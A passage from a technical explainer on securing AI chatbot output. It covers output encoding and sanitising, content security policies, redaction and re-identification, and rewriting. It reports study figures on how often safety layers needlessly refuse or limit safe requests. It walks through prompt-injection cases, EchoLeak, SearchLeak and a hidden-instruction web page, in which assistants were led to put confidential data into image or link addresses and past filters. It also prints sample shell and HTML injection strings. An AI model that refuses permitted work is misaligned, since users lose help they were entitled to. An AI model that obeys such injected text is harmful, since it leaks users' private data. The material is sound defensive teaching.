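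That remedy was sensible, but it depends on good translations, which are hardest to check in the languages with the least data. In a trial with Amharic, the model that checked whether translations had kept their meaning rejected 29 of 30 accurate ones. Astroware turned this check off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba and relied on simpler ones. François and colleagues list the shortage of multilingual safety tests as a major gap, so many developers may not know how well their classifiers work outside English.

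False positive rates are likely to differ between social groups for similar reasons. Berlin and Swanda found that the smallest GPT-5.4 model sometimes labelled discussions of stereotypes as hate speech because it matched words and did not apply the exclusions in the policy. Such mistakes would most affect people who talk about prejudice they have experienced. A detailed policy can explicitly exclude these conversations, and larger models applied the exclusions better. To find out whether that is enough, a developer has to measure false positives separately for each group and language, using ordinary conversations as well as harmful ones.

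Some disagreements are about the policy itself, such as whether a chatbot should help with a harsh satire of a politician or explain how to avoid paying for a film. More training data will not settle these. François and colleagues, reporting on a 2024 meeting of more than 45 specialists, argue that the communities most affected by harm should help define it, and that services need tools suited to different cultures. Open classifiers make this easier. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, one of the models in Berlin and Swanda's study, judges content against whatever policy the developer supplies, and it applied the long definitions almost as consistently as much larger models.

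Detailed policies also make disputes more visible, because a critic can object to a written rule about public figures more easily than to the unstated habits of a model or a team of annotators. The three leading models in the study still disagreed 191 times under the long definitions. Berlin and Swanda examined a sample of these disagreements and found that most were ambiguous, with the verdict depending on how suspicious one was of the user.

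### Holding back a release

A company that considers its safeguards too weak can also delay the model. Anthropic's chief executive announced such a delay in an essay on 30 November 2026. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people can misuse a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how it tests them. Output classifiers are one such safeguard. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures can keep up with development. According to Prokerala's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*, the models had not met the standards that the company considers necessary for more capable systems.

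The decision is compatible with the good results from January, which covered questions about weapons put to Claude Sonnet 4.5. A more capable model could give more dangerous answers or help with other kinds of misuse. Each false negative would then do more harm, so a miss rate that was acceptable for an older model may be too high for a new one. Anthropic could catch more by lowering the threshold, but it would also refuse more harmless requests. Reducing both kinds of error takes a better classifier, and a delay leaves time to build one.

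## Making output harmless to the program that receives it

A reply that is fit for people to read can still break the program that receives it. Most such failures are injections, in which a program interprets data as commands.

MITRE's CWE-116 explains injection in terms of structured messages. A database query, a web page and a shell command all combine fixed parts that a programmer wrote with data that fills the gaps. The receiving program uses certain characters to tell the two apart. If the data contains one of those characters, the program may parse the message differently from how the programmer intended.

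A developer can test for injection by first putting a plain word such as "kettle" where the model's text will go and noting which commands or tags the receiving program parses. The developer then replaces the word with the model's text. If the program now parses an extra command or tag, the text has injected something, whether or not anyone intended it to.

In one of MITRE's examples, a chat program has two commands, SAY and BAN, and only administrators may use BAN. The web page checks the command at the start of each line, but the server behind it also accepts several commands on one line, separated by a vertical bar:

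```
line sent            SAY hello world|BAN user12
web page finds       SAY, which anyone may use
server runs          SAY hello world
                     BAN user12
```

Writing the bar as `%7C` would keep it inside the greeting. MITRE expects such flaws to be common in message formats that companies design for themselves, where automated tools may miss them. Developers who connect a model to their own software often invent formats like this.

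### One reply, three destinations

Suppose the shop's model writes a short note for Ann Lee's parcel:

```
Ann's kettle & lamp <gift>
```

The note is harmless, and the program displays it on a web page, saves it in a database and prints it on a label. Three of its characters have special meanings, which differ between destinations:

| Character | Web page | SQL command | Unix shell |
|---|---|---|---|
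| `'` | Can end the value of an attribute | Starts or ends a piece of text | Starts or ends a quotation |
| `&` | Starts an encoded character | No effect inside text | Ends a command and runs it in the background |
| `<` | Starts a tag | No effect inside text | Makes a command read from a file |

On the web page, a browser takes `<gift>` for an unknown tag and displays only "Ann's kettle & lamp". HTML encoding prevents this:

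```
Ann&#39;s kettle &amp; lamp &lt;gift&gt;
```

The browser converts the codes back and displays the note as the model wrote it. The encoder has to replace the ampersands first, because otherwise it would also encode the ampersands in its own codes.

For the database, the program could double the apostrophe, as with O'Reilly, but a programmer would have to remember this in every query. OWASP recommends parameterised queries for all database operations that involve model output. In a parameterised query, the program sends the command and the values separately:

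```
command     INSERT INTO notes (order_id, note) VALUES (?, ?)
value 1     88213
value 2     Ann's kettle & lamp <gift>
```

The database parses the command with question marks in place of the values, then fills in the values. An apostrophe in a value therefore cannot change the command, and the database stores the note unchanged. HTML encoding would be a mistake here because the database would store `Ann&#39;s`, and the printed label would show `&#39;` instead of an apostrophe.

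The simplest way to run the label program, `print-label`, is to paste the note into a shell command. The note's apostrophe then opens a quotation that never closes, so the shell reports an error. If the note were only `kettle & lamp`, the shell would print a label with the word "kettle" and then look for a program called `lamp`.

The best treatment is to avoid the shell. Most programming languages can start another program directly and give it a list of arguments, as in this line of Python:

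```
subprocess.run(["print-label", "Ann's kettle & lamp <gift>"])
```

The label program receives the whole note as one argument, and no shell interprets special characters in it. But many programs treat an argument that starts with a hyphen as an option, so a note that began with `--copies=500` might make the program print 500 labels. The caller can prevent this by putting a bare `--` before the note, which many programs accept as the end of the options.

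Parameterised queries and argument lists are safer than encoding because they keep commands and data separate, so programmers don't have to remember which characters to escape. A server can't keep markup and text separate in this way because it sends a web page as a single string, but a script in the browser can set an element's `textContent`, which inserts text without parsing it as HTML.

Other destinations need treatments of their own:

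| Destination | What can go wrong | Usual treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Address of a link | `javascript:` runs code, and HTML encoding leaves it unchanged | Permit only addresses that start with `https:` |
| Column name in a query | A placeholder can hold only a value | Choose the name from a fixed list |
| File path | `../` leads to another folder | Let the program choose the file name |
| Spreadsheet cell | Text that starts with `=` becomes a formula | Store the cell as text |
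| Terminal | Invisible codes change what the reader sees | Delete control characters |

### The wrong encoding

An encoding that protects one destination can create an attack on another. MITRE gives the example of a program that encodes a user's name for HTML and displays it in a greeting. The program then puts the same encoded name into a shell command that lists the files in the user's folder.

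HTML codes start with an ampersand and end with a semicolon, and a shell treats both as the end of a command. MITRE's attacker enters an apostrophe followed by `pwd`, a harmless command that prints the name of the current folder. If the program writes the apostrophe as `&apos;`, the shell receives:

```
cd /home/&apos; pwd; ls -l

cd /home/      runs in the background
apos           fails, because no such command exists
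pwd            runs, although it came from the user
ls -l          runs
```

A check for semicolons in the original name would have found nothing, because the attacker never typed one. The result depends on which code the encoder uses for the apostrophe. With `&#39;`, a typical Unix shell treats everything from the `#` onwards as a comment, so the command fails in a different way.

MITRE notes that published vulnerability reports seldom describe faulty encoding as the underlying cause, because security advice puts so much emphasis on checking input. A programmer who cleans text only once, when it arrives, will probably encode it wrongly, since its destination isn't known at that point. It is better to keep the original text and encode it separately for each destination.

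### When the destination is another model

When output goes to a second model, for example one that summarises reports written by the first, no encoding can guarantee safety. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) explains that in ordinary injection an interpreter runs text because of its syntax, whereas in prompt injection a model follows text because of its meaning. Models therefore have no equivalent of the apostrophe that a programmer can double to keep text from running as SQL.

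The closest substitute is probably Spotlighting (Microsoft, 2025). The program marks the untrusted text and tells the model not to obey anything inside it. It can put a random marker at each end of the text, insert a special character between all the words, or convert the text into base64, a code made of letters, digits and a few symbols. Microsoft calls the technique probabilistic, meaning it makes attacks less likely to succeed but cannot rule them out.

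### How an HTML sanitiser works

Most chat windows display headings, lists and bold type, so the program cannot simply encode the whole reply. It has to let some HTML tags through and stop others. An HTML sanitiser does this in five steps:

1. It parses the HTML into a tree, in which each element contains the elements and text inside it.
2. It visits every element and removes those whose tags are not on a list of permitted ones.
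3. It removes every attribute that is not on the list from the elements that remain.
4. It checks the addresses of links and removes those that would run code.
5. It writes the tree out as HTML again.

Applied to a reply about Ann's order, the steps have this effect:

```
before     <p onclick="f()">Your <b>kettle</b> ships today.</p>
           <script>g()</script>
           <a href="javascript:h()">Track it</a>

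after      <p>Your <b>kettle</b> ships today.</p>
           <a>Track it</a>
```

The sanitiser removes the paragraph's click handler and the script, and it disables the link but keeps its text. It also catches the earlier link whose colon was written as `&#58;`, because the parser has already decoded the address.

Removing an element normally removes everything inside it. That is right for a script, but if the model puts the word "Sale" inside an outdated formatting tag, the reader loses the word too. *HTML Sanitizer API* (Braun, Heiderich and colleagues), the draft specification for the browser's built-in sanitiser, includes an option to remove the tag but keep its contents. The sanitiser cleans those contents first, since they may contain forbidden tags.

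The built-in function `setHTML()` omits the fifth step. Braun and colleagues warn that if a developer writes the tree out as a string after all, the string no longer counts as sanitised. According to web.dev's *Safe DOM manipulation with the Sanitizer API*, Chrome and Edge also support the function from version 146, but Safari does not. A site with Safari visitors therefore still needs a separate library.

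### Allowlists and blocklists

A sanitiser can use an allowlist of tags to keep or a blocklist of tags to remove. Either list can be incomplete. If a developer leaves table tags off an allowlist, readers see a reply without its table, somebody complains, and the developer adds the tags. A dangerous tag missing from a blocklist lets an attack through, and the page may look normal.

Allowlists also handle changes in browsers better than blocklists do. Browsers regularly gain new tags and attributes, and Braun and colleagues warn that these additions can make previously safe markup dangerous. A blocklist lets a new tag through until someone learns that it is dangerous, whereas an allowlist removes it by default.

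A blocklist takes a lot of work. The draft specification, for example, lists seven elements and 88 attributes, such as `onclick`, to remove everything that could run a script. Browser makers are responsible for handling any further attributes of this kind that they invent.

This blocklist is a sensible second barrier because the companies that maintain it also build the browsers. It applies even when developers supply their own configuration. Braun explains in *Composing Sanitizer configurations* that no configuration of the safe functions is supposed to let a script through.

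However, the blocklist covers only scripts. MDN's documentation page *Default sanitizer configuration* notes that the default settings also remove items useful for spoofing or for clickjacking, which tricks people into clicking something other than what they see. A custom configuration loses this protection unless the developer adds it back. In Mozilla's example, the default settings remove an image. Replacing them with a short blocklist, such as one that removes only videos, lets images through again.

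Even a good allowlist can miss script gadgets, which are pieces of ordinary-looking markup that a JavaScript library on the page interprets as instructions. Braun and colleagues advise developers to check the libraries they use, because the sanitiser cannot recognise every gadget.

### Links and images that send data out

An image with an ordinary web address contains no code, so a sanitiser that removes only scripts leaves it in the reply. The image can still leak data when the browser fetches it. If its address is `https://example.com/logo.png?order=88213`, whoever runs example.com learns the order number, even if the image doesn't exist. Links can leak data in the same way, but only when someone clicks on them.

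This problem dates back to at least 2023. Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Fixes Data Exfiltration Vulnerability in Azure AI Playground* reports that Microsoft had fixed it in Bing Chat and Anthropic in Claude, while OpenAI had declined to fix it in ChatGPT. It keeps recurring in new products. By late 2025, the programmer Simon Willison had 41 posts on attacks that steal data through chatbots. One describes how a web page with hidden instructions could make the model in Google's programming tool Antigravity collect passwords and code.

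The simplest defence is to show text descriptions in place of outside images. If a product needs images, the program can allow them only from a list of approved hosts. It should parse each address before comparing the host, because an address that starts with `https://shop.example` may belong to `shop.example.net`, which is a different site.

An even safer design for the shop is to have the model return a product number and the program look up the image, so the model never writes an address.

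Some companies fetch outside images through their own server. This hides the reader's location from the outside site, but it doesn't stop the leak, because the company's server still requests the full address with the data in it.

Links are harder to handle, since people expect an assistant to cite its sources. A program can show the full address and ask for confirmation before opening it, but few readers would recognise private data encoded in a long address. Allowing links only to known sites protects readers better, though it also blocks some useful references.

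### Two leaks from Microsoft 365 Copilot

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs reported a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's e-mails and files. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes how an outsider could exploit it by e-mailing an employee. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question, Copilot could retrieve the e-mail, follow the instructions in it and put confidential data into the address of an image. The employee's browser would then fetch the image without a click.

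Microsoft used a classifier to detect injected instructions, a filter to remove outside links and images from replies, and a content security policy to limit the hosts from which the page could load images. Markdown has several ways of writing links and images, and the filter recognised only the most common one. The policy permitted a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address it received, so the data left through Microsoft's own server.

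Converting the Markdown to HTML before cleaning it, as recommended earlier, would have avoided the filter's fault, because every Markdown notation for an image produces the same `<img>` tag.

Reddy and Gujral (2025) report in *EchoLeak* that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers in May 2025, before public disclosure on 11 June. There was no evidence that attackers had used it. According to the paper, Copilot now also strips embedded images and the overlooked kind of link from outside content before the model reads it.

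A year later, Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) described a different fault in the enterprise version of Copilot. A link to Copilot's search page could contain instructions for the model, and a single click on the link ran them. Copilot could then search the victim's mailbox and put what it found, such as a security code, into the address of an image.

Microsoft neutralised HTML in Copilot's replies by marking each reply as code, so that the browser would display tags as text, but only after the model had finished writing. By then the browser had already displayed the unfinished reply and fetched the image. This time the data left through Bing. The policy permitted requests to Bing, and Bing's image search fetches addresses on request. Microsoft rated the vulnerability critical and has fixed it.

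Bing was already on the list of permitted hosts that Ravia published in 2025, so fixing the Teams route evidently left others open. Aim Labs and Varonis both sell security products and so have some incentive to report dramatic findings, but Microsoft acknowledged and fixed both flaws.

Varonis recommends sanitising replies at the moment of display. A chat window can do this while the model is still writing by cleaning the whole reply so far each time a new piece arrives, before displaying it. Cleaning the whole reply also catches a tag split between two pieces.

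### Content security policies

A content security policy is a set of rules that a website sends with a page and the browser enforces. For example:

```
Content-Security-Policy: default-src 'self'; img-src 'self' https://images.example.com
```

This policy lets the page load resources only from its own site, except for images, which can also come from images.example.com. It also blocks scripts written directly into the page, including `onclick` attributes. If the sanitiser misses such an attribute or an image from an unlisted host, the browser will not run the attribute or request the image.

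W3C's draft standard, *Content Security Policy Level 3* (2026), describes policies as an extra layer of defence and "not a replacement for careful input validation and output encoding". One reason, illustrated by the two Copilot leaks, is that a browser can check only the requests it makes itself. If a permitted server redirects the browser to another site, the browser checks the new host too, but it cannot check an outside address that the server fetches on its own. Developers therefore have to find out what each permitted host can do, as well as who owns it.

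Naming a particular folder on a host gives limited control, because after a redirect the browser checks only the host. Browsers do this because checking the folder too would let malicious sites discover where other sites redirect their visitors.

Specialists have disagreed about whether restricting images is worthwhile. In a 2016 discussion, one participant argued that it stops stolen data from leaving in an image's address. Artur Janc, an engineer at Google, replied that even the strictest policy is poorly suited to preventing such theft if an attacker can already run code on the page. His objection applies less to chat windows, where a model's reply can leak data through an image without running any code. Restricting images blocks that route, but it doesn't stop data from leaking through links that a reader clicks.

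Mozilla started work on content security policies in 2009 but says too few sites adopted them, because existing sites need major changes and continual expert review. A new chat product can avoid most of this work by starting with a strict policy. A developer of an older site can use a report-only mode, in which the browser reports what the policy would block without blocking it. These reports can contain text that an attacker wrote, so a program that displays them has to encode them too.

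Policies can also protect a site when programmers forget to sanitise. With a feature called Trusted Types, the site can permit `setHTML()` and block the unsafe ways of inserting HTML, so a forgotten sanitiser causes a visible error instead of a vulnerability.

### Why a classifier is not enough

Output classifiers judge whether content is harmful to people, and they are usually right to pass a note about a kettle and a lamp. But the apostrophe in that note still breaks a carelessly written query. A more accurate classifier wouldn't solve this, because the note is acceptable and only needs to be handled differently depending on which program receives it.

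Classifiers trained to recognise attacks sometimes miss them. In EchoLeak, an e-mail got past Microsoft's classifier because the attacker addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned an AI. Ravia adds that too few good examples of real attacks exist to train such classifiers well.

Even a small miss rate matters when an attacker can keep trying. Suppose a classifier catches 99% of attacks and its mistakes are independent. The chance that at least one of 100 attempts gets through is:

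```
1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63
```

A real attacker would probably do better by learning from each failure. A parameterised query protects against the hundredth attempt as well as the first, because it doesn't depend on recognising an attack.

Classifiers also block text that needs no blocking. If a student asks how cross-site scripting works, a good answer contains a script tag, which a classifier may flag. HTML encoding lets the student read the answer safely.

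Microsoft similarly calls its classifier probabilistic and its blocking of known leaks through images and links deterministic, meaning that the blocking is certain to stop a particular attack. It prefers deterministic defences where they exist, but nobody has yet found a deterministic way to detect indirect prompt injection. SearchLeak came to light 11 months after Microsoft published this account, which suggests that deterministic defences are certain to work only on routes that developers have found and closed. A classifier can sometimes stop an attack on a route they have missed, so it is worth running one alongside the other defences.

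## Redacting and rewriting harmful text

Encoding a reply doesn't change what it means to a person, so a program has to redact or rewrite harmful text such as a customer's telephone number or an insult. Either change can ruin a good answer by removing or altering words it depends on.

### How redaction works

A redaction program usually works in four steps:

1. It finds the sensitive spans, the stretches of text that it should not pass on.
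2. It decides what to do where spans overlap.
3. It chooses a treatment for each span, such as deletion or a label.
4. It replaces the spans from last to first, so that the positions of the earlier ones stay correct.

The simplest way to find a span of text to redact is with a pattern, such as three digits, a space and four more digits for a telephone number. Patterns are fast and predictable, but this one would also match a part number in the same format, and it would miss a telephone number written out in words.

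A trained recogniser also uses the surrounding words. One example is OpenAI's Privacy Filter, an open model released on 22 April 2026, according to Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data* (2026). It labels every token in a text in a single pass. The labels cover eight kinds of detail, including names, addresses, account numbers and passwords, and mark where each one begins and ends.

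Privacy Filter found 98% of the personal details in a standard test set, and 94% of what it flagged was correct. But if it missed 2% of details independently, it would leave at least one personal detail in about 18% of texts that contain ten.

Privacy Filter can also remove too much. In OpenAI's example, an e-mail confirms that a product will launch on 18 September 2026, and the filter replaces the date with a label. The reader no longer knows when the launch is, although the date reveals nothing private.

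Microsoft's *Presidio Anonymizer* describes how Presidio, a widely used open-source toolkit, handles spans of text after a recogniser has marked them. If one span lies inside another, Presidio anonymises the longer one. If two spans partly overlap, it replaces both, so "George Washington Square Park" can become a person label followed by a location label. It can't correct an incomplete detection, so if the recogniser marks only "Inigo" in "Inigo Montoya", the surname stays in the text.

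The treatments differ in what they leave for the reader:

| Treatment | "Ann Lee called from 555 0134" becomes | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "called from" | The sentence breaks, and the reader may not know why |
| Label | "[name] called from [phone]" | Different people look the same |
| Partial mask | "A** L** called from 555 ****" | The visible characters are still clues |
| Numbered stand-in | "[person 1] called from [phone 1]" | Facts about one person stay linked |
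| Realistic stand-in | "Eva Moss called from 555 0178" | The reader may believe it |

Presidio can also encrypt a detail so that someone with the key can recover it. It can instead replace the detail with a hash, a fixed-length code calculated from the original. Plain hashing protects telephone numbers poorly, because an attacker can calculate the hash of every possible number and look for a match.

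Numbered stand-ins distinguish people when a text mentions several of them. With plain labels, "Ann told Bea that Ann's doctor had called" becomes "[name] told [name] that [name]'s doctor had called", and the reader can't tell whose doctor it was. *Source code for tau_eval.models.presidio*, part of the tau-eval toolkit for testing anonymisers, keeps a table of the names it has replaced and gives each one a number. The program has to keep that table for the whole conversation, or "person 1" may be Ann in one reply and Bea in the next.

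### How often people remain identifiable

Removing a name often fails to hide who the person is. A reply about "the hospital's only night-shift pharmacist" still identifies her to every colleague.

In *RAT-Bench*, Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 redaction tools prevent this. They created profiles by adding invented names and numbers to American census records, then had a model write medical conversations, chatbot sessions and meeting transcripts about the people in them. Each profile supplied one direct identifier, such as a telephone number, and five indirect ones, such as date of birth, state and occupation. After redaction, they had GPT-4.1 try to infer the missing details.

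The researchers counted a person as re-identified if GPT-4.1 recovered either a direct identifier or enough indirect details to give a better than one in five chance of picking the right person out of the US population.

| Tool | Details in standard form | Details in unusual form | Details only implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| No redaction | 100% | 98% | 32% |
| Azure | 22% | 33% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1 with a prompt from Anthropic | 26% | 58% | 19% |
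| Presidio | 41% | 77% | 30% |
| Average of all 12 tools | 44% | 69% | 28% |

When details appeared in standard form, the tools removed most direct identifiers, and people were mainly recognisable from indirect ones. But the tools missed many direct identifiers that had unusual spellings or formats. Azure had the lowest rates for explicit details partly because it deleted a lot of harmless text. In a smaller test, Presidio left 48% of people identifiable in English but 88% in Spanish and 86% in Chinese, while GPT-4.1 did about equally well in all three languages.

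The researchers picked profiles whose details nearly always point to one person, so these rates don't apply to people in general. The rates still show that a tool can find most of the details in a text and fail to protect the person, because a date of birth narrows the search far more than a gender does.

Krčo and colleagues also tested a method in which, over several rounds, one model tries to identify the person and another removes the clues it used. With the exact list of details to protect, the method reduced re-identification to 2% for details in standard form. With Presidio's general list, the rate was 56%. A company therefore needs to know which details matter in its own texts, but it often won't know them all in advance.

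An attacker with a search engine can do more. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, wrote 822 synthetic interviews from public information about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit. They asked language models, most of them with web search, to name each person. To test defences, they used 143 interviews in which at least one of 12 model set-ups had already identified the person.

After Presidio masked the names and other entities, at least one set-up still named the right person in 85.3% of these interviews. The average success rate of the 12 set-ups fell only modestly:

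| Treatment of the interview | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 75.1% |
| Mask names and other entities | 62.0% |
| Mask, then paraphrase | 45.9% |
| Redact passages chosen by a model trained on earlier attacks | 35.1% |
| Replace true details with false ones | 34.2% |

Masking changed just 0.42% of the characters. Much of the identifying information was in ordinary phrases with few names for a recogniser to find, such as a job description combined with a project and a time period.

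False details worked better but made the interviews untrue. Some models still named the right person because they treated the contradictions as transcription errors. False details could also lead a searcher to someone unconnected with the text. Wen and Li point out that this moves the harm to another person instead of removing it.

The model trained on earlier attacks is more promising, because it learns which phrases attackers use. But Wen and Li tested it against the same models whose attacks it had learned from, so it may do worse against new ones. The 85.3% is also not an estimate for the public, since everyone in the study had details online and a model had already solved the interviews used in this test.

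Redaction is still worth doing because it stops a casual reader from seeing a telephone number and makes identification harder. But OpenAI describes its Privacy Filter as "not an anonymization tool", and a company that publishes redacted transcripts as anonymous takes a considerable risk.

### Having a model write the reply again

Redaction works well for details that a program can remove individually. It works poorly for a hostile tone or dangerous instructions, where the harm is spread over several sentences. In those cases, the program can ask a model to rewrite the whole reply, using either the model that wrote the draft or a second one.

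*PL-Guard* (Chatterji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares two methods. In one, a judge model reads the request, the draft reply and a written policy, and returns a verdict with a reason. The model that wrote the draft then receives all of this and writes the final reply.

The second method, PL-Guard itself, asks a model a series of true-or-false questions about the request and the draft. It takes the probability the model gives to "true" as the answer to each question and combines the probabilities with fixed rules. One request in the study was "How do I blow up a balloon?", which the original model refused to answer. The rule for an unnecessary refusal multiplies two of the probabilities:

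```
the reply is a refusal          0.867
the request is harmless         0.621
unnecessary refusal             0.867 × 0.621 ≈ 0.54
```

The result is above the 0.5 threshold, so the repair step tells the model to answer helpfully. If a rule for harmful help passes the threshold, the recommendation is "refuse_or_rewrite". The model then receives the request, the rule probabilities and the recommendation, but not its earlier draft.

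Leaving out the draft prevents the model from copying harmful passages from it, but also loses any useful ones. For harmful drafts, the model is instructed to refuse briefly and offer a safe alternative, so the repair step is closer to replacing the reply than rewriting it.

The researchers tried both methods on 200 unsafe and 250 safe prompts, with a separate model scoring the final replies:

| Method | Unsafe prompts that got harmful help | Safe prompts refused or needlessly limited |
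|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 22.0% | 2.0% |
| Policy added to the prompt | 0.0% | 33.2% |
| Judge, then revision | 6.0% | 5.2% |
| PL-Guard | 0.5% | 14.4% |

PL-Guard gave harmful help on one unsafe prompt, compared with 12 for the judge method, but it refused or limited 36 safe requests, compared with the judge method's 13. The better choice depends on how much harm a wrong answer could do. Both methods took about 30 seconds per request on the researchers' computer, a long wait in a chat window, compared with 12 seconds for the model alone.

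The table doesn't show how much useful content remained, because a curt refusal and a careful partial answer to an unsafe prompt both count as successes. Chatterji and colleagues also warn that the model may ignore the recommendation, and they call for separate tests of the repair step.

### Editing only the words that raise the score

Targeted editing changes only the words that make a classifier reject a text, to keep more of the original. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) describes LLaDA-Guard, a single model that can score a text, locate the harmful words and replace them.

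Most classifiers of this kind read a text and predict a single word, "safe" or "unsafe". LLaDA-Guard works in the opposite direction and measures which label better explains the text. It is a masked diffusion model, a language model trained to fill in hidden words anywhere in a text using the words on both sides. To score a text, it hides a random 15% of the tokens and calculates how probable the original words are, first with the label "unsafe" and then with "safe". It does this for three random selections of tokens per label. The score *s* is the difference:

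```
s = log p(text | unsafe) − log p(text | safe)
```

A positive score means that "unsafe" explains the words better, and the formula given earlier for probes turns the score into a probability. To find the words responsible, the model masks one token at a time and calculates the score again:

```
effect of token i = s − (s with token i masked)
```

Suppose the shop's chatbot writes, "Only an idiot would use this kettle without its lid." With invented but plausible numbers, the scores might be:

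| Text | Score | Probability of unsafe | Effect of the masked word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete sentence | 2.0 | 88% | |
| "Only" masked | 1.6 | 83% | 0.4 |
| "idiot" masked | −1.5 | 18% | 3.5 |
| "kettle" masked | 2.1 | 89% | −0.1 |

"Idiot" has by far the largest effect, so the program masks it and uses the model to fill the gap with the label set to "safe". A second classifier checks the result. If it still classifies the text as unsafe, the program masks more words and repeats the process until the text passes or the number of edits reaches a limit.

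The model might well fill the gap with "expert". "Only an expert would use this kettle without its lid" is polite and fluent, but it turns a rude safety warning into a suggestion that experts use the kettle without a lid.

As a classifier, LLaDA-Guard had an average F1 score of 84.9 out of 100 across six test sets, about the same as WildGuard's 84.8 and higher than the largest Qwen3Guard model's 82.8. Its probabilities were also closer to how often it was right. However, scoring takes more computation, because three selections for each of two labels require six passes through the model, while an ordinary classifier needs one. Masking every token of a 50-token text in turn would add about 300 passes, although many can run at the same time.

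The rewriting results need more caution. Lek and colleagues tested rewriting only on prompts, so they did not measure how well it works on a model's replies. Another classifier, Qwen3Guard with 8 billion parameters, judged success. With the largest of five editing limits, the study gives these shares of prompts that Qwen3Guard came to accept:

| Set of prompts | Accepted after rewriting |
|---|---|
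| XSTest | 99% |
| ToxicChat | 55% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17% |
| Average given in the paper | 60.7% |

The three figures actually average 57.0%, and the paper does not explain the difference. The figures vary very widely around either average. Replacing a few words probably works best on short prompts with one obviously harmful phrase, and poorly when the harm runs through the whole text.

Masking words one at a time located the harmful ones better than the usual alternative, which picks the words a classifier gives the most attention. With the smallest editing limit, masking got 37.6% of prompts accepted, compared with 21.3% for the attention method using LLaDA-Guard and less using the other classifiers.

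Qwen3Guard is an imperfect classifier, with F1 scores of about 69 on ToxicChat and 68 on OpenAI Moderation. The program also keeps editing the prompt until Qwen3Guard accepts it, which gives each harmful prompt several chances to be accepted by mistake.

Lek and colleagues did not measure whether the rewritten prompts kept their meaning, and their example suggests that some did not. A request to "describe the best ways to cause the end of the world" became a request to "understand the concept of the universe". The new request is harmless, but the answer would not help a novelist planning a disaster story. They call the rewriting experiment a proof of concept, which seems fair.

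Maljkovic, Briglia and colleagues (2026) measured meaning in *Harnessing Hyperbolic Geometry for Harmful Prompt Detection and Sanitization*. Their program edits prompts for image generators. It finds the words that most influence a detector, then deletes each one or replaces it with an opposite from a thesaurus. If the thesaurus has no suitable opposite, a language model suggests a safe word.

After deletion, the detector accepted 85% of the prompts, compared with 65% after replacement. Replacement kept more of the meaning, with average similarity scores of 0.82 and 0.87 on two measures. To calculate such a score, a model turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the program compares the directions of the two lists:

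```
similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (length of a × length of b)
```

Two embeddings that point in the same direction score 1. The scores have a weakness here, because the program replaced words such as "naked" with opposites such as "clothed", and the new prompts still scored as very similar to the old ones. That may be the right change for a picture, but replacing a word with its opposite in a sentence of advice could be disastrous.

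The same detector selected the words and scored the result, so any harmful text it missed counted as clean. A separate test was less favourable. When the researchers searched a collection of images using harmful captions, the first result was never safe. After they cleaned the captions, it was safe about 49% of the time with each of their three editing methods.

### Scoring a rewrite

Text detoxification, which makes abusive sentences polite while keeping their meaning, faces the same conflict between safety and meaning. Researchers in this field use three scores, each between 0 and 1. Style transfer accuracy (STA) measures whether the offence has gone, similarity (SIM) whether the meaning remains, and fluency (FL) whether the result reads well.

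A program can easily get a perfect score on one of them alone. Returning the original sentence preserves all of its meaning, and replacing every insult with "Thank you for your message" removes all of the offence. The joint score J therefore multiplies the three for each sentence and averages the results over all *n* sentences:

```
J = (1/n) × sum of (STA × SIM × FL)
```

A shared task is a competition in which research teams work on the same problem and data. For the 2025 detoxification task at CLEF, a European conference, *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (2025) gives a version of the similarity score that also uses a rewrite by a person:

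```
SIM = 0.4 × similarity(original, rewrite)
    + 0.6 × similarity(human rewrite, rewrite)
```

For the kettle sentence, suppose the human rewrite is "Don't use this kettle without its lid." Four possible outputs might score as follows, again with invented numbers:

| Output | STA | SIM | FL | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Never use this kettle without its lid." | 0.95 | 0.4 × 0.80 + 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
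| "Only an expert would use this kettle without its lid." | 0.95 | 0.4 × 0.90 + 0.6 × 0.80 = 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Original sentence, unchanged | 0.05 | 0.4 × 1.00 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.03 |
| "Thank you for your message." | 1.00 | 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.03 |

The two outputs that avoid the task score close to zero, as they should. The misleading sentence about experts has the second-highest score, 0.60, because it shares most of its words with the original. A team's average of 0.60 could come from a program that always makes small, harmless mistakes, or from one that is usually excellent but occasionally reverses a warning.

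Multiplying each sentence's scores before averaging also matters. Suppose a program makes one sentence polite but loses all its meaning, and keeps another's meaning but leaves it abusive. Both products are 0, so J is 0. Averaging first would give 0.5 for STA and 0.5 for SIM, and their product would be 0.25 even though both rewrites failed.

The results depend heavily on how a competition measures each part. Earlier work scored fluency with ChrF1, which counts the short runs of characters that an output shares with a human rewrite. *SynthDetoxM* (2025) warns that this coarse measure can distort J. The 2025 task used xCOMET, a trained model. *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* reports that, in the organisers' experiments, xCOMET's scores agreed almost perfectly with people's judgements of fluency. J scores from before this change therefore can't be compared directly with later ones. The newer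 measure is spreading to other languages, and *The Tatoxa System for Text Detoxification in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) uses it for Tatar.

*ylmmcl at Multilingual Text Detoxification 2025* (2025) describes an entry that also used a classifier to control its rewriting. The system looks up offensive words in a list, rewrites the sentence, and refines it further depending on the classifier's output. The official STA score also comes from a classifier, so such a system can raise its score by learning to produce text that passes classifiers, without improving the text as much for readers.

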